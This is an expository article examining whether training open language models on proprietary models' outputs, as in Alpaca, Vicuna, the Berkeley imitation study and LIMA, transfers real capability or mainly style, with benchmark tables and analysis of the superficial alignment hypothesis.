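# Whether imitating proprietary language models transfers capability or only style

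## What imitating a proprietary model involves

Model imitation is the training of one language model on text written by a stronger, proprietary model, which a company sells access to while keeping its inner workings private. A developer sends prompts to a system such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini or Claude, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Students are cheap to make and often sound very much like their teachers, but since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether the similarity extends beyond style. The student may have learned little more than the teacher's tone and layout, the training may have brought out abilities the student already had, or it may have given the student new knowledge and reasoning.

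Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well throughout a very large collection of text. The result is a base model. Its weights encode facts and patterns from the text, but it has been trained only to continue documents, not to answer people. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights, mostly responded to plain instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where an answer should end.

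The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the base model to predict those answers token by token, so that it learns to answer questions. Companies usually add further rounds of training on human preferences. An imitator fine-tunes a base model whose weights are available, using the teacher's answers in place of answers written by people. This leaves pretraining unchanged, so anything the student gains from the teacher must come from fine-tuning, which usually uses far less text than pretraining.

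### What the interface shows and what it hides

Customers use a proprietary model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts text and returns text. The company does not share the model's weights, architecture, training data or next-token probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note when they define model imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*.

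At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, and then outputs one. Customers usually see only that token, though OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that also returned its probability and those of up to five likely alternatives. Newer products often withhold even these probabilities. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed the setting as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers pay for these tokens but cannot see them through the API. Anyone imitating such a model through the API therefore gets its answers but not its reasoning trace.

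### Training on text and training on probabilities

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ the teacher's answer to it, and $p_\theta$ the probabilities that the student computes with its current weights $\theta$. Imitation minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's text in the place of human examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\right]$$

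At each position in the answer, the loss depends on the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to lower the total. Prompt tokens usually do not count. The same formula applies to tokens that carry content and tokens that carry style. An answer of two hundred tokens may hold its one checkable fact in three of them, and much of the early training signal therefore concerns phrasing and layout. This is a reason to expect style to transfer quickly, whether or not anything else does.

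Distillation in its classical form uses more of the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with classifiers of images and speech to which they had full access, and trained a small network to match the large one's whole set of probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to text. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for the vocabulary, the word-by-word version is

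$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{L} \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \, \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<n})\right]$$

The difference is the inner sum, which trains the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every token, including the ones it did not write. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities of wrong answers hold much of the information: a good image classifier gives a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot, and those ratios reflect how the network generalises. Because such probabilities are often close to zero, they raised the "temperature" of both networks during training, a setting that flattens the probabilities so that the small ones have more influence on training. In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they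 corrected the student's bias against 3s, which is a single number in the network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits, which contain information about 3s that plain labels for those images do not.

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls training on a model's output probabilities "soft" distillation and training on the text it generates "hard" distillation. Someone imitating a proprietary model through an API is mostly limited to hard distillation.

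Text sampled from a teacher model can, in principle, carry capability to a student. Kim and Rush wrote down an ideal objective in which the student matches the teacher's probability for every complete answer, and observed that it equals the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the teacher. The loss on sampled teacher text therefore estimates the full objective. Given enough samples on enough prompts, a large enough student could learn the teacher's behaviour on those prompts from text alone. Learning through an API is less efficient, because each answer is one draw from a distribution that the imitator never sees whole. Their experiments also suggest that text can carry capability. They trained small translation models on the single best translation that a search through the teacher's output could find, and on English to German this worked better than matching probabilities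 word by word.

The student also trains only on continuing the teacher's text, which is a handicap because in use it must continue its own. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that one early mistake can lead the student into a passage unlike anything in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. They address this by having the student write its own attempts and training it on the teacher's probabilities for each token of those attempts. An imitator who sees only the teacher's text doesn't have these probabilities, so cannot use this method.

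### The ChatGPT copies of early 2023

The method behind the first well-known copies of proprietary models came from *Self-Instruct*, which trained GPT-3 on its own output rather than a stronger model's. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand. They then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks as examples, had it produce new instructions with answers, and removed near-duplicates and malformed items, until they had about 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score on a set of unseen language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human-written data, scored 40.8. In a sample of 200 training items, one of the researchers judged only 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable.

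In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models whose weights leaked within about a week. In March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford introduced *Alpaca*, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They generated the examples with a simplified version of the Self-Instruct procedure, using a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Generating the data and fine-tuning the model cost less than $600 in total. In a blind comparison, five students from the group preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The group reported that Alpaca's answers were short because text-davinci-003's were, and that it made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma had replaced it decades earlier. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research,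 partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

LMSYS made the most widely repeated claim at the end of that month, when it announced *Vicuna*, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. Training cost about $300, and LMSYS said the model had "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality. The figure came from 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, estimation puzzles, coding and mathematics. For each question, the team put both models' answers into one prompt and had GPT-4 score each out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, a ratio of 92%. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific", warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of code and mathematics, and said that Vicuna was weak at reasoning, but these caveats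 circulated less widely than the 90% figure.

A leaked Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, while saying that they disagreed with it, and Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau wrote that volunteers were fine-tuning small models for about a hundred dollars, and that the best results were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Cheap fine-tuning methods and the number of people experimenting mattered as much to his case as imitation did, and he called Vicuna's evaluation "suspect". Still, Alpaca, Vicuna and related models were among his main examples. If he was right about them, any company that sold access to a model was also selling the means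 to copy it. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested that belief.

### Broad and local imitation

Vicuna is an example of broad imitation, the attempt to copy a teacher model across everything it does. Its training conversations covered whatever ShareGPT's users happened to ask, and its developers hoped it would also answer as ChatGPT would on questions outside that data.

Local imitation copies a model's skill at a specific task. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to copy only an OpenAI model's skill at a few programming tasks, such as translating code between languages or summarising it. They sent the model items from existing datasets under a fixed instruction, discarded responses that failed a set of rules, and fine-tuned two much smaller models, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, on the rest. The smaller models beat the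 OpenAI model on those tasks by 10% on average. A model that specialises in one format and is trained only on the filtered responses has some advantages on a narrow test.

Kim and Rush's translation models were also local imitators, trained to match their teacher on one task, so their success is weak evidence that imitation can produce a general chatbot. When the test resembles the training prompts, a modest sample of the teacher's text can be enough. Broad imitation has to cover a far larger range of prompts and, as Gudibande and colleagues point out, also requires the student to generalise as the teacher does to whatever the training data leaves out.

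### Four things a student might gain

A student model that outperforms its base model may have gained any of four things. One is style, which is the tone, length, layout and wording of an answer. If a student is asked for the capital of Tanzania and replies fluently and directly that it is Dar es Salaam, the reply has the style of a good answer but is wrong, because the capital is Dodoma.

Elicited ability is something the base model had but did not readily show. For example, a base model given only a question about the capital of Tanzania might respond with more quiz questions, but answer "Dodoma" when the prompt starts with a few questions and their answers. The fact was already in the weights, and fine-tuning only made it easier to reach. A fact is new if no prompt would have drawn it from the base model and the student now gives it even when the question is worded differently from the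 training example. New reasoning is harder to tie to a single answer. It would show in the student solving kinds of problems that the base model failed under any prompt, with quantities and situations absent from the teacher's examples.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capability come almost entirely from pretraining. If it is right, nearly all the improvement from imitation comes from changing the model's style and drawing out capabilities it already has.

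### Measuring the gain

A ratio like Vicuna's 92% says little about any of this, because it gives the student credit for whatever the base model could already do. In the same series of tests the untuned LLaMA-13B scored 513 when paired with Vicuna's 694, so a model with no imitation training at all stood at 74% of Vicuna's level. A better measure starts from the base:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{base score}}{\text{teacher score} - \text{base score}}$$

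In an invented example, the base model scores 20, the student 30 and the teacher 70. The student has 43% of the teacher's score but has closed only (30 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 20%, of the gap between the base model and the teacher. This share is negative if fine-tuning lowers the score, and it exceeds 100% if a local student beats its teacher. Hinton and colleagues reported a figure of this kind in 2015. Their speech recogniser scored 58.9% when trained normally and 60.8% after distillation, while the group of ten models that taught it scored 61.1%, so more than 80% of the improvement carried over.

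The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the base score. If a better prompt had raised the hypothetical base model's score from 20 to 28, the same student would have closed only about 5% of the gap. A high share also does not prove that the student learned anything from a teacher. *Self-Instruct* fine-tuned GPT-3 on GPT-3's own output, and the resulting model closed 97% of the gap when InstructGPT is treated as the teacher in the formula. The model had learned to follow instructions, which was most of what that test measured.

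Tests with answers that one can mark right or wrong are less easily satisfied by format, and five of them recur in this literature:

- Natural Questions consists of factual questions that people typed into Google, with answers in Wikipedia.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine, and mixes recall with reasoning.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs each one against a set of tests.
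- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, with 15 problems to a paper and a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer to each.

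## The case that imitation copies style and leaves capability unchanged

Gudibande and colleagues tested the "no moat" belief by fine-tuning base models of several sizes on different amounts of ChatGPT's output, then comparing each imitation model with both its base model and ChatGPT. The imitation models soon sounded like ChatGPT, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best one's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitation models' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed flat or fell.

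### How the group built its students

The group built its students from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-weight OpenAI model from 2019, and from the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA. For broad imitation, the group assembled a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix without querying ChatGPT, because users had already posted many of its answers online. The group started with 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English text. Another 27,000 answers came from HC3, a public collection in which ChatGPT and people answer the same questions, and 10,000 came from Discord servers where members could talk to a ChatGPT bot. The group varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens by using smaller and larger portions of this mix.

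The prompts were varied. The group used BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, to measure how much each user query overlapped with the most similar other query. The average score was 8%, against 61% for an established instruction dataset of similar size. When the group read 50 of the ShareGPT queries, it classed 31% as requests to write something, 16% as general questions, 16% as coding and 4% as summarisation.

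The group built two narrow datasets for local imitation, which it also called targeted imitation. The first copied the form of the Natural Questions benchmark. The group took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more like them, until it had 6,000 short questions with answers of a few words. For the second dataset, ChatGPT summarised 200,000 passages from a dataset of Reddit posts. The group tested the students trained on these summaries on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

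The researchers fine-tuned all the student models for one pass through the data, using the standard loss on ChatGPT's tokens. They then tested the models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly on MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval and GSM8K.

### More data and larger bases

Training the 13-billion-parameter student on more imitation data from ShareGPT-Mix did not improve its benchmark scores, which stayed close to those of untuned LLaMA or fell below them on all four tests. Larger base models produced better students on all four tests. The group concluded that ChatGPT's lead came from the capability of its base model, and that open developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

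The learning-rate schedule complicates the result on data. The group raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 steps. Each step covered 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens, so this took about 65 million tokens. If every run followed this schedule, students with less data than that finished before the rate reached its full value, while students with 150 million tokens spent more than half their training at the full rate. The comparison would then vary both the amount of data and the learning rate, and more training at the full rate could account for some of the decline.

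The result on base size also needs care, because a larger base model scores higher even without imitation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Vicuna's developers, reports MMLU scores of 35.2 for untuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and 47.0 with 13 billion. Gudibande and colleagues' graphs of benchmark score against model size include the students and ChatGPT but not the untuned models, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the rise existed before fine-tuning.

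There is better evidence for the importance of the base. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion weights on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written examples. (Their first author had also led *Self-Instruct*.) The average score over six tests followed the amount of pretraining:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average after identical fine-tuning |
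|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The models hardly differ in size or tuning data, so the 23-point spread must come almost entirely from the base models. This comparison also avoids a limitation of the Berkeley study, which used size as a proxy for quality.

Better base models are expensive, however. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) estimated in *LLaMA* that pretraining their 65-billion-parameter model took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, whereas Vicuna's fine-tuning cost about $300. Only a few organisations could act on the advice to build a better base model, and everyone else had to wait for one of them to publish its weights.

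### Broad and local imitation on two tests

The group's most detailed results compare a broad and a local student built on the same base model. The last two columns below give the share of the gap closed, calculated from the group's published scores.

| Test and base size | Base | Broad | Local | ChatGPT | Gap closed, broad | Gap closed, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
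| Natural Questions, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |
| News summaries, 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 37% | 40% |
| News summaries, 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 27% | 50% |

On Natural Questions, the contrast is as sharp as the group claimed. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on a large, varied set of ChatGPT's answers lowered its score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training the same base model on six thousand short questions and answers raised its score from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT.

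It is less clear what the local students learned. The base scores of 17 and 20 match the 16.8 and 20.1 that Touvron and colleagues reported for LLaMA with no examples in the prompt. (The Berkeley group wrote in one place that its Natural Questions test used three examples and in another that it used none.) With five examples in the prompt and no change to the weights, Touvron's group got 22.0 and 28.1 from the same two models, equal to or better than the local students' 22 and 27. With 64 examples, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 31.9, slightly above ChatGPT's 31.

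The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts, and ChatGPT might also have done better with more examples. Still, if 28.1 is the right starting point for the larger model, local imitation did not narrow the gap at all. Most of its apparent success may have been elicitation, because LLaMA had already learned many of the answers and the 6,000 examples may have trained it to answer trivia in two or three words. Natural Questions is therefore also poor evidence of a large knowledge gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT, although the group used it as a main example.

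On summarisation, the results for broad and local data differ less than the paper suggests. It says that models trained on broad data improved "only slightly" and that those trained on local data closed the gap substantially, but at 7 billion parameters broad imitation closed 37% of the gap and local imitation 40%. The difference is larger at 13 billion, where broad imitation closed 27% and local imitation half.

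These scores count the single words that a summary shares with a reference summary, and a model can raise its score by writing at the right length and in the right register. The group also counted shared pairs of words, which are harder to match by accident. On pairs, broad imitation closed 22% of the gap at 7 billion weights and local imitation closed 32%. At 13 billion, they closed 5% and 33%. Broad imitation therefore taught the larger LLaMA little about summarising beyond what raises the single-word score.

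In the table, the broad student also scored higher on both tests when its base grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. The gain came from the larger base's own higher scores, since the share of the gap that imitation closed hardly changed on Natural Questions and fell on summaries.

### How closely the students copied ChatGPT's style

To measure style, the group compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT varies from one attempt to the next, so even a perfect copy would not match a given answer exactly. The group therefore had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time and used the match between its two answers as a rough ceiling. With that ceiling in the teacher's place, the gap-closed measure works for style as well. These are the figures for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA:

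| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Base | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed at 20M | Gap closed at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 53% | 97% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 70% | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 79% | 94% |
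| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 102% | 100% |

The student model fully matched ChatGPT's tone after training on 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in this comparison. Layout took longer, but with 150 million tokens the student used lists almost exactly when ChatGPT would. Word overlap improved least between 20 and 150 million tokens and ended furthest from its ceiling. It also depends most on content, since two answers that make the same points tend to share nouns and verbs as well as phrasing. On Natural Questions, broad imitation widened the same base model's gap with ChatGPT by 45%.

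In the best-known example of this result, the group asked ChatGPT and its own best student how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a system by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the system's choices directly according to the rewards that follow, which vary a lot between attempts. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the training signal steadier. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The student produced the same layout, with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary, but claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when in fact it uses none. A reader who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

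The student models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. They became less toxic as they trained on more data, as measured on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to make language models produce offensive text. Gudibande and colleagues thought the students had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. They counted this as a benefit because a developer with a good base model could get safer behaviour without paying people to write examples of it.

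Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect on ToxiGen, a test whose prompts invite hateful statements about groups of people. LLaMA-13B wrote toxic text 82.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 2.5% of the time after training on ShareGPT conversations. ChatGPT, the model being imitated, did so 27.7% of the time. Wang's group suspected that their models had learned to refuse anything moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusal against helpfulness.

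### Why style would transfer and knowledge would not

The group's explanation is the difference in scale between pretraining and fine-tuning. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and the group thought it unreasonable to expect an imitation dataset a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data to make up the difference. The largest imitation set was in fact about 6,700 times smaller, with 150 million tokens compared with the 1 trillion Meta used to pretrain LLaMA-13B.

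On this account, fine-tuning is a "simple knowledge extractor", an idea the group credited to John Schulman of OpenAI. It trains a model to draw on knowledge from pretraining, so imitating a better model adds little to the student's knowledge and may even train it to guess. The student can copy tone and layout without new knowledge because its pretraining data already included millions of confident, well-organised explanations. It only has to learn to write that way by default.

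Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, drew a similar conclusion from how fine-tuning changes a model's output. Models tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, learned only how to begin a response and which style tokens to use. When they trained all the weights instead, the models' knowledge got worse, which fits the fall in scores on Natural Questions.

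The argument from scale is a convincing reason to doubt that 150 million tokens could reproduce everything ChatGPT knows, but a much weaker reason to doubt that imitation could transfer a single skill. The 6,000 trivia examples were a tiny fraction of the size of ShareGPT-Mix and moved the score by seven points, so the match between data and test mattered more than volume. The knowledge-extractor view can also explain that result, if the examples showed LLaMA how to give answers it already knew. But in that case a low score after broad imitation doesn't show that an ability is missing, because the data may only have failed to bring it out.

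### The preprint and the conference version

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) became known as a preprint, which stated its conclusion more harshly than the version published at a conference the next year. The preprint's abstract called imitation "a false promise" and said that current methods could bridge the capability gap only with "an unwieldy amount of imitation data" or a more capable base model. The conference abstract said that imitation is useful for training models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but that it falls short of its full promise "in many ways" and that adding more imitation data is not enough to bridge the gap. It also described better base models as a "higher leverage action", where the preprint had said "highest leverage action".

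The preprint did not include results for GSM8K or summarisation. The summarisation results were the study's most favourable to broad imitation, which may partly explain the later, milder wording. By then the preprint's harsher wording had already spread, and The Decoder's *Open-source language models are no match for GPT-4 and co, study says* had repeated the phrase about an unwieldy amount of data.

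Both versions conclude that a company with a much stronger base model has an advantage that imitation does not easily remove. A company that fine-tunes a publicly available base on its own data is more exposed, because a competitor with an equally good base can copy the resulting behaviour from the model's outputs. The group therefore considered Sernau's memo half right, since fine-tuning alone gives a company little protection but a strong base does protect it.

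### Other results with ShareGPT data

Two other groups trained LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations in 2023, and both saw benchmark scores rise. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 169,000 examples from ShareGPT:

| Test | Base | After ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning problems) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
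| HumanEval, ten attempts per problem | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
| TyDiQA (questions on a given passage, 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% |

These students remained far behind ChatGPT, and one score fell badly. But the near-doubling on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley group's finding that broad imitation improved none of its benchmarks. In response to that study, Wang's group agreed that existing datasets did not bring students close to the best proprietary models, but argued that imitation could still give large improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

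Vicuna's developers found that more imitation data raised MMLU scores. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA's score rose from 35.2 to 37.3 with 4.8 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations, to 44.1 with 184 million and to 47.1 with 370 million. The last score closes 34% of the gap to GPT-3.5 and matches that of the untuned LLaMA with nearly twice as many weights.

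GPT-4's ratings of the same students' conversations hardly changed with the amount of data, at 5.95, 6.04 and 6.00 out of ten. Three thousand conversations were enough for the students to learn the style GPT-4 preferred, but most of the gain on MMLU came with more data. This supports the Berkeley group's claim that style transfers quickly and contradicts its claim that capability does not improve. The groups used different data, training settings and prompts, and it is not obvious which of these explains the disagreement.

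A higher score does not prove that the student model gained anything from ChatGPT. Wang's group tested the models on MMLU without examples, which puts an untuned base model at a disadvantage. With the usual five examples, the same base model scores 47.0, only 2.3 points below the ShareGPT student. Data produced without a proprietary model also gave better results than ShareGPT on some tests. Training on FLAN V2, a collection of existing language tasks, brought LLaMA-13B to 50.6 on MMLU, and training on worked solutions written by people brought it to 40.0 on GSM8K, against 27.0 with ShareGPT. On these tests, practice on relevant tasks mattered more than a strong teacher, and ShareGPT may have helped mainly because it included such tasks.

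The kind of data also had a large effect in *QLoRA* (2023). Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 150,000 examples, or repeating it more often, added at most half a point on MMLU, while switching datasets changed the score by 1.5 to 8 points. The Berkeley group varied the amount of broad data widely but used only one broad mixture, so it tested the amount, which was the less important factor. It listed its simple method of collecting data as a limitation, which Microsoft soon addressed by training Orca on longer explanations from GPT-4. More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes a dataset of good examples selected from two existing datasets. It was 14% smaller than one and 27% smaller than the other, and gave better results than both across a set of benchmarks.

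### Tests that penalise a long answer

ShareGPT conversations train a model to write several paragraphs, but Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference, which is usually a name or a date. Gudibande and colleagues' prompt asked for one or two words, so a student that replied with a sentence would have scored zero on a question even if the sentence contained the right name. They attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. That explanation weakens one of their main results, because a fall from 20 to 15 could mean that the student lost facts or that it stopped giving short answers.

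The fall on TyDiQA gives some reason to suspect the second. In that test the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, so a model does not need to know the fact, and the scoring penalises extra words. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, training on the three datasets with the longest answers lowered LLaMA-13B's score from 43.2 to between 23.5 and 33.4, while training on the four with the shortest left it between 40.9 and 50.2. Wang's group suggested instead that the models had forgotten some of their other languages because most of the datasets were in English, and both explanations could be true. Length does not explain everything, since some datasets with fairly short answers also caused large drops.

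Few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples before the question, may create a similar problem. They are written for base models, which continue a pattern. The Berkeley group wrapped them in the markers that separate a user's turn from the student's, so a student trained on conversations received what looked like one long user message. This cannot fully explain the lack of improvement, because the student did not improve on MMLU either, and the Berkeley study scored MMLU only by which answer letter the student gave the highest probability.

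### Limits of the comparison with ChatGPT

The group knew nothing about ChatGPT's pretraining data and warned that it might have included some of the test questions. If so, ChatGPT's scores were too high and the gaps too wide. If ChatGPT's true score on Natural Questions were 28 instead of 31, for example, the local student at 13 billion weights would have closed 88% of the gap, not 64%. The broad student's share would still be negative, because it scored below its own base model.

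The group had also tested only plain fine-tuning, and noted that using the teacher in reinforcement learning might work better. Ye and colleagues (2025) went beyond plain fine-tuning in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. In their method, the student writes its own answers, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell them apart from the teacher's. The student trains to raise the score the discriminator gives it, while the discriminator keeps learning as the student improves. This lets the student learn from its own attempts without access to the teacher's probabilities, which earlier on-policy methods needed.

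The method consistently beat fine-tuning on the teacher's text. On a set of real user conversations, the student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But this student started out much stronger than LLaMA-13B, and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. GPT-4o rated the answers, and the 2023 students had also looked competitive with ChatGPT on similar tests, so the result does not settle whether the student gained capability.

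*SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the dominant way to distil from closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The Berkeley group's training method is therefore still typical, but its base models and data are not.

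## The case that the base model already holds the capability

On Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B scored about as well with five examples in its prompt as it did after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples from ChatGPT. Some researchers think most imitation likewise draws out abilities the base model already has, so the student model gains little from its teacher even when its performance improves.

That view rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model's training text includes forum arguments, exam papers, recipes and advertisements, and the model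 can continue a prompt in any of these styles. Under the hypothesis, alignment makes one style the model has already learned, the helpful answer, its default.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, and they offer a formal version. But Zhou and colleagues did draw a testable prediction from the hypothesis. If alignment mainly selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

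### A thousand examples

The group, most of whom worked at Meta, collected exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of existing language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers had to share the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only answers that scored at least 10, ran to between 1,200 and 4,096 characters and were not in the first person. People wrote these answers, so the resulting model, LIMA, was not trained to imitate a proprietary model.

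LIMA's base model was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, five times the size of the largest model in the Berkeley study. A second set of team members wrote 230 test prompts, and the group took 70 more from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to each prompt with another model's. They rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003, whose outputs Alpaca was trained on). These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent.

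The comparison with Alpaca is the most relevant to imitation. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which were generated by the proprietary model text-davinci-003. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on a thousand answers written by people. Length may explain part of this preference. Alpaca had learned to give short answers like text-davinci-003's, while the answers in LIMA's training data averaged nearly 700 tokens, and raters often favour longer answers whether or not they are more correct.

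The group also varied the data, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and asking ChatGPT to grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6:

- For quality, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set gave grades half a point higher.
- For diversity, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Stack Exchange did significantly better, though the group acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways too.
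- For quantity, they increased the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold. The grades did not improve.

The result on quantity is weaker than it looks, because the grades ChatGPT gives could plateau even while a model's knowledge or reasoning improves. When Vicuna's developers added more ShareGPT data, GPT-4's ratings stayed flat even though the model had improved in this way.

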